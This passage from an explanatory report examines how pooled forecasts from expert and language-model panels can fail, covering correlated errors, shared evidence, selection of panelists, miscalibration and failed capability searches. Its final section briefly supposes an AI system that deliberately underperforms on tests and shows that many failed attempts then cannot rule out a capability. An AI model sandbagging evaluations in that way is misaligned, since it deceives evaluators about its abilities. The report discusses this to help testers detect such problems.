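The expert expects AI to make a typical attack 10% more damaging, but average damage in the model falls by 44%. Murray and colleagues believe this effect helps explain why the AI systems of the time appeared to reduce the risk in two of their nine scenarios. The simulated experts also expected those systems to mislead attackers or slow them down.

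The human experts became much less certain about extreme losses as the imagined AI system improved, while the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern. A simulated panel may therefore miss the extreme losses that matter most in analysing catastrophes.

### Whether personas are separate judges

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much of the disagreement in the ransomware questions came from the personas and how much from the base model, meaning the language model that answers as them:

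| Average difference per question | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Before any discussion, changing the model affected the answers twice as much as changing the persona. Mediation then removed about four fifths of the disagreement between personas but less than a tenth of the disagreement between models. A panel run on one model can therefore end up almost unanimous while the same personas run on another model settle on a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

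The personas' expertise also made little difference to the average estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" for the malware questions, the averages changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) calls it "persona collapse" when a model given different personas behaves much the same as each of them.

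More distinctive personas can make the first answers more varied, but may not improve the discussion. In a pilot of 60 group discussions, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) built personas from people's real survey answers. With these personas, the measure of initial diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human figure of 18.8. In the human discussions, people brought their preferences into line with the considerations they shared. The model groups came to agree more about the considerations, but their preferences showed no clear change.

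### Errors that models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them in a panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone. But the errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

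Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. Across 130 models, κ rose with ability, so replacing weak panelists with stronger ones may make a panel less diverse. Goel and colleagues warn that this could undermine juries of models.

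Both studies used questions with known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so a surprising event produces a large error for everyone. Two perfect forecasters would always state the same probability and have an error correlation of 1, even though neither was biased. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points.

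A less accurate model can still improve a panel if its errors differ from those of the other members. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace in the best combination of models, although it was only the third most accurate on its own. Its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

### Confidence in a safety case

Model panels can be used to help decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case for the claim that an AI system could not seriously help cyberattackers. It proposes a Delphi panel of language models to estimate how likely the basic claims in such an argument are to be true.

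They found that even a small part of the argument needed extremely high confidence in each claim. That part had seven claims, all of which had to hold. If the claims are independent, 95% confidence in all seven requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven would be only about 70%.

To be useful here, a panel would have to reliably distinguish 99.3% from 95%, but the panels in *Scalable Delphi* missed benchmark scores by about five points on average. Barrett and colleagues value a model panel mainly because outsiders can repeat it and inspect its reasoning, although a repeatable estimate can still be wrong every time. They conclude that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, but that trying to quantify it can improve the safety case.

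### AI forecasters and human crowds

Forecasting questions with known outcomes test models' judgement more directly. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. Thirty-one questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally good. The models could not have learned the answers in training, because the questions were about future events.

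*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes other early studies that were less careful. They tested models on events from before the end of their training data, or let them search the web and find articles published after the outcome. In a stricter test in the summer of 2024, the best model listed had a Brier score of 0.122 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the public's median forecast and 0.096 for superforecasters.

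By mid-2026 the evidence was still mixed. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* describes the best AI systems as approaching skilled human forecasters, but the two studies it cites for this are from 2024, and one is the silicon crowd paper. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The models were substantially less accurate than the market, even when Douven compared them with the market's forecasts from the date each model's training data ended. The models could not search the web, so current systems with search may do better.

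Douven also found that pooling helped. A formula with model weights fitted to 160 older questions was more accurate on 94 newer ones than any single model or simple average. Old questions can be misleading, however, as the leading models' advantage over small ones was 35.8% on the original question set but only 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training data ended.

### From benchmark scores to catastrophes

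Lorenz and Fritz describe passing their tests as necessary for a panel to be reliable, but not as proof that its estimates are correct. The benchmark tests were also easier in several ways than estimating the risk of a catastrophe. For example, the panels could see how similar agents had scored, and their estimates on CyberGym were furthest off when the hidden agent had beaten every agent they were shown. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe always requires that kind of extrapolation.

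An average error of five percentage points hardly matters when a panel estimates the success rate of an agent that solves 60% of its tasks, but it is much more serious for a rare event. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance and the panel estimates 5%, it has overstated the risk fiftyfold.

Agreement with human specialists doesn't make up for the lack of a direct test, because specialists can all be wrong, as the forecasters of the laboratory trial were. A model panel that agreed with them would have made the same mistake while seeming to confirm their forecast. Language models could easily repeat specialists' mistakes, since they learn from what specialists write. Spiro found some sign of this, as the models' errors across five subjects resembled those that human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed, but five subjects are too few to establish it.

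## Assumptions whose failure defeats pooling

The members of a panel, whether people or language models, can all make the same mistake, and a hundred attempts at a task can all fail for the same trivial reason. When an assumption behind pooling does not hold, the pooled result often looks more certain than it should.

### Judges whose errors move together

Suppose n judges estimate a quantity, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so

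$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

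With r = 0.3, fifty judges are worth about 3.2 independent ones, and no panel can be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Ten judges are already worth 2.7, so the other forty add only about 0.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to find how many judges a given target requires. At r = 0.3, it takes 21 judges to match three independent ones, and no number of judges can match four. At r = 0.1, four judges are enough to match three independent ones.

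Measured correlations among language models are often higher than 0.3. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 model judges that checked product data, so the 21 together were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 model judges was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.0 independent judges on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

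Correlation is also hard to detect from the judges' answers, because judges who share an error don't disagree about it. The expected variance among their answers is only (1 − r)σ². An analyst who treats fifty judges with r = 0.3 as independent would report a standard error of about 0.12σ instead of 0.56σ, so the confidence interval would be less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

An analyst who has questions with known answers can test whether judges' errors are independent by counting how often every judge is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for nine language models on 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one question, but they were all wrong on 51. About half of the wrong answers on those questions were "contradiction", which was the right answer to only 16.5% of the full set. This suggests that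 the models shared a habit of giving that answer too often.

The best remedy is to lower r by finding judges who use different data and methods. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. An analyst can also group judges by source. Suppose three specialists rely on the same published study and put a risk at 9%, 10% and 11%, while a fourth uses other data and says 2%. The plain average is 8%. Averaging the first three and then averaging the result with the fourth gives 6%, which is an improvement only if the two sources deserve about equal weight.

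### A bias that everyone shares

Errors can be uncorrelated from one question to the next and still lean the same way. If every judge's answers are too high by b on average, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Suppose judges share a bias of b = 10, and their random errors have a standard deviation of σ = 20 and a correlation of r = 0. The expected squared error is 500 for one judge, 108 for the average of fifty, and just over 100 for the average of a million. Adding more judges can't bring it below 100, which is the square of the bias.

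An analyst can't distinguish a lasting bias from a shared mistake about one question by looking at that question alone. Over many settled questions, a lasting bias produces errors that don't average out to zero, and the analyst can subtract the average error from new forecasts. This correction works only if the bias carries over to the new subject. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, so a correction learned from either subject would have made forecasts on the other worse.

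### Majorities with the same evidence

Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right, but only if voters are right or wrong independently. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that such independence is seldom realistic, because in courtrooms and many expert panels everyone judges the same body of evidence. Adding jurors may help the group interpret that evidence correctly, but it can't make the evidence more reliable.

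Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of trials, and in those trials each juror is right 70% of the time. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading, perhaps because a convincing witness is lying, and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Overall, a juror is right in 62% of trials. The table compares this jury with one whose members are also right 62% of the time but err independently.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
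|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

The jury with shared evidence can't be right more than 80% of the time, because the evidence is sound in only 80% of trials. When the evidence is misleading, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. One juror is right 30% of the time, while a majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time.

A large group can do worse than one of its members even when each member is right more than half the time overall. Suppose the evidence is sound in 45% of trials, when each juror is right 90% of the time, and misleading in the other 55%, when each is right 40% of the time. A single juror is right in 62.5% of trials, but a very large jury is right in only 45%, because it is nearly always wrong when the evidence misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition that rules this out: for any margin, jurors' chance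 of being right must be above 50% by that margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. Larger groups then become more reliable, though never infallible if some evidence misleads.

A respected colleague can have the same effect as misleading evidence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts a 1989 result that one highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group is. In the version that *Bridging Dependence* (2026) attributes to Boland, Proschan and Tong, the leader is as competent as everyone else. Suppose everyone is right 60% of the time, and each voter copies the leader with probability 20% and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so the majority in a large group will almost certainly be wrong too. Overall, a large group is therefore right only about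 as often as its leader, 60% of the time.

In this model the correlation between two votes is the square of the copying probability, which is only 0.04. The formula for the effective number of judges equates a huge group to 25 independent voters, whose majority would be right 85% of the time. That formula measures the precision of an average and can greatly overstate the accuracy of a majority vote.

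An analyst can detect the problem by asking each voter what evidence decided their vote. If most name the same witness or study, it is better to check that source than to add voters.

### When discussion helps and when it hurts

Discussion can spread errors through a panel as well as evidence. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a very mild form of influence on 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 answered six questions, such as how many murders the police registered in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, participants saw everyone's answers, only the average, or nothing. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

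Participants who saw other people's answers became more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. On average, an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle to capture it.

The result is less damaging to averaging than the title suggests. By the Diversity Prediction Theorem, if the variance of the answers falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. The exchange did little harm to the group's average, but it would have misled an analyst who used the spread of the final answers to judge uncertainty.

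Lorenz and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few very high guesses distorted the ordinary mean. When the correct answer was 198 murders, the first guesses had an ordinary mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174. They also note that the negative effects were weaker on easier questions and among more confident participants.

Other experiments found that social influence improved accuracy. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, report similar improvements whether people saw all the other estimates or only their average. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a finding, since replicated in several settings, that averaging the answers small groups agree on is more accurate than averaging the answers of a large crowd of independent people.

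*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* links these conflicting results to the answers people start with. Suppose three people guess 20, 50 and 400. Their geometric mean is 74 and their ordinary mean is 157. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the ordinary mean, the geometric mean rises to 112, which is closer to the truth if the true answer is 100 but further from it if the answer is 50. Similarly, in Zurich, the geometric mean was too low on all six questions. Seeing the higher ordinary mean pulled people's estimates upwards, and the group's error fell slightly.

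The kind of information people exchange probably also matters. The participants in Zurich saw only numbers, so they couldn't tell whether a high guess came from knowledge or a mistake. In a small group that has to agree on an answer, someone who knows a relevant fact can explain it. Several small groups that don't talk to each other also make partly separate errors, which averaging can still reduce. If all the participants met in one room, they could all end up making the same error.

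An analyst can measure influence by recording private estimates before and after discussion. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that people revise towards a weighted geometric mean of their own estimate and the one they are shown:

$$\text{revised}=\text{own}^{\,1-w}\times\text{shown}^{\,w}$$

Someone who says 100, sees 400 and changes to 200 has moved halfway on a log scale, so w = 0.5. Someone who changes only to 110 has w = 0.07. Madirolas and de Polavieja use these differences to identify people who resist influence, and rely more on their estimates. This should help if people who hold firm usually know more, but some of them may just be stubborn. A simpler precaution, as with panels of language models, is to pool the second estimates but judge uncertainty by the spread of the first estimates.

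### Who agrees to take part

A panel can misrepresent its field even if every panelist is careful, honest and independent. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 450 put the risk of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 300 at 1% and 250 at 10%. An organiser invites all of them to join a panel. In panel A, the specialists who put the risk at 10% are the keenest to join, and 50% of them accept, compared with 20% of the 1% group and 10% of the 0.1% group. In panel B, 10% of the most worried group and 50% of the least worried group accept, while the middle group's rate stays at 20%.

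| Estimate | Whole field | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450 | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 250 | 125 | 25 |
| **Median** | **1%** | **10%** | **0.1%** |
| **Mean** | **2.8%** | **5.7%** | **1.1%** |

The two medians differ a hundredfold, although each person's estimate is the same in both cases. The median protects against a single extreme answer, but in this example it is much more sensitive to selection than the mean. Ten times as many respondents would give the same medians with narrower confidence intervals, which would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

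The direction of the bias is often hard to guess. People who worry about a risk may be more willing to spend weeks estimating it, while people who find the subject silly may refuse or drop out. But an organiser who recruits through industry contacts could get the opposite bias.

An organiser can check for selection by comparing those who accept with those who decline on known traits such as field, employer or past statements. The organiser can also ask everyone for a quick estimate in the invitation, since some people who refuse a month's work will answer one question. If the acceptance rates in the example were known, the organiser could recover the true median by counting each unworried member of panel A ten times, each middle member five times and each worried member twice. In practice the organiser has to weight by traits such as profession, which are only loosely related to people's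 opinions.

When most people decline, the remaining answers can't bound the median of the whole group. Nine of the 43 specialists approached for the ransomware study took part. The median of all 43 would be the 22nd answer in order, and with 34 missing it could be almost anything.

Selection also affects a panel's competence. If a specialist who is right 80% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60% of the time, and all three err independently, their majority is right only 74% of the time. If more members who are right 60% of the time are added, the group needs 13 members before its majority beats the specialist alone. An organiser with good evidence of such a gap in accuracy can give the specialist more weight.

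### Honest forecasts that pool badly

A pooled forecast can be miscalibrated even if every forecaster is calibrated. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) attributes this to incentives, arguing that when forecasters' beliefs are positively correlated and the event is less likely than not, each gets the best expected Brier score by reporting a lower probability than they believe. In a simulation with five forecasters, a correlation of 0.5 and an event that happened 30% of the time, the share of events the pooled forecast missed rose from 2.8% to 20.3%.

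Wang assumes that the true probability equals the average of the forecasters' beliefs. Suppose two forecasters' beliefs average 30% and have a correlation of 0.5. If one of them believes 50%, she expects the other to believe about 40%. On Wang's assumption the event then has a 45% chance, so she gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 45% rather than 50%.

But if events that this forecaster puts at 50% happen only 45% of the time, the forecaster was never calibrated. Let the two beliefs be b₁ and b₂. If the truth is their average and both forecasters are calibrated, each must expect the other's belief to equal their own. It follows that E[b₁b₂] equals both E[b₁²] and E[b₂²], so

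$$E[(b_1-b_2)^2]=E[b_1^2]-2E[b_1b_2]+E[b_2^2]=0$$

The paper's argument requires both forecasters to be calibrated and the truth to be the average of their forecasts. These conditions can hold together only if the forecasters agree on every question.

The claimed direction of the bias doesn't follow either. A forecaster who believes 10% would expect the other forecaster to believe 20%, and would report 15%, which is above their own belief. Reports move towards 30% from both sides, and their average stays at 30%.

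Some of Wang's own results also count against the explanation. The simulation's average bias is given as −0.375, but honest reports average 0.3, and probabilities can't fall below zero. With five forecasters, the bias in another table is −0.353 when beliefs are uncorrelated and −0.357 when the correlation is 0.5, so correlation can hardly be the cause. Wang also tested nine ways of pooling on three real datasets, two on network intrusions and one on card fraud. The models' forecasts had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the average gap between the pooled probabilities and the observed frequencies was never more than 0.038. (Fraud made up only about 1% of its dataset, so a small gap there is easy to achieve.)

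An older and sounder reason for pooled forecasts to be miscalibrated does not involve incentives. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora that any nontrivial mixture of two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity is uncalibrated, along with related results for yes-or-no events. The fair and two-headed coins from the discussion of pooling rules show why. Two judges watch separate flips of the same coin and estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Each judge is perfectly calibrated, answering 2/3 after seeing heads and zero after seeing tails.

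| Flips seen | Average forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| One head, one tail | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0 | 0 |

The average is too cautious because it doesn't add up the judges' separate evidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, also warns that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts may be underconfident. It describes non-linear pools as a remedy, including one that passes the average through an adjustable curve. Detecting the underconfidence and fitting the curve both require questions whose answers are known, so neither can be done for a catastrophe.

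Deliberate misreporting is a separate danger. Suppose four panelists put a risk at 1%, and a fifth believes it is 5% and wants the published average to be 5% too. The fifth can get this by answering 21%. Using the median would remove the temptation in this case.

Prizes can distort forecasts too. If a hundred people say 30% and only the best forecast wins, another person who believes 30% should say 29%. That answer wins outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time, while an answer of 30% can only tie. Paying everyone according to their own Brier score avoids this.

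Wang instead recommends paying forecasters for how much they improve the pooled forecast, and offers a proof that honesty is then always best. The proof assumes that honest reports make the pool as accurate as possible, which isn't true of the two coins. If the panel's average is scored by the Brier rule and the other judge is honest, a judge who sees heads should say 78% instead of 67%, because the average of honest reports is too cautious.

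### Obstacles that stop every attempt

Attempts can all fail for the same reason, just as judges can all make the same error. For example, several teams testing whether an AI agent can break into a practice server may all give it tools that can't read the server's file format. The task may be broken, so that the server never returns the flag even after a perfect attack. A system that deliberately underperforms on tests can also fail every attempt, however many teams take part.

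Let s be the probability that such an obstacle blocks every attempt by a system that has the ability. If nothing blocks it, each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is

$$s+(1-s)(1-p)^k$$

If a shared obstacle could make every attempt fail, more attempts cannot lower the probability of missing an ability below the probability of that obstacle. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a system with the ability would have a 10% chance of success on each unobstructed attempt. If no shared obstacle is possible, fifty failures lower the probability of the ability from 50% to 0.5%. With a 20% chance of a shared obstacle, the same fifty failures lower it only to 17%, and a million more would leave it there.

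A failed search therefore limits the success rate of a particular set-up, not the ability of the system. By the rule of three, 300 failures in a row show with 95% confidence that the model, harness, tools and budget together succeed less than about 1% of the time. If someone supplies the missing tool, the old failures provide almost no information about the new success rate. A verified success doesn't have this weakness, because an obstacle that someone has overcome can't have made the task impossible. (False successes are a separate problem, which depends on the checker.)

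Testers can look for shared obstacles before they draw conclusions from failures. If a person can solve the task with the agent's tools and permissions, the task isn't broken and the tools are sufficient for at least one approach. Testers can also give the agent an easier task that needs the same tools, or start it halfway through the original. When many attempts stop at the same step, the logs from that step are worth reading before anyone runs more attempts.

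In the example, suppose these checks cut the chance of a shared obstacle from 20% to 4%. After fifty failures, the probability that the system has the ability would then be 4% instead of 17%. No number of further attempts without the checks could lower it that far. The checks can't cover every obstacle, because a person and an agent may need different tools, and a system that underperforms on the hard task may do its best on the easy one. A useful report of a failed search therefore lists the models, tools, budgets and number of attempts, so that a later team can see what remains untried.
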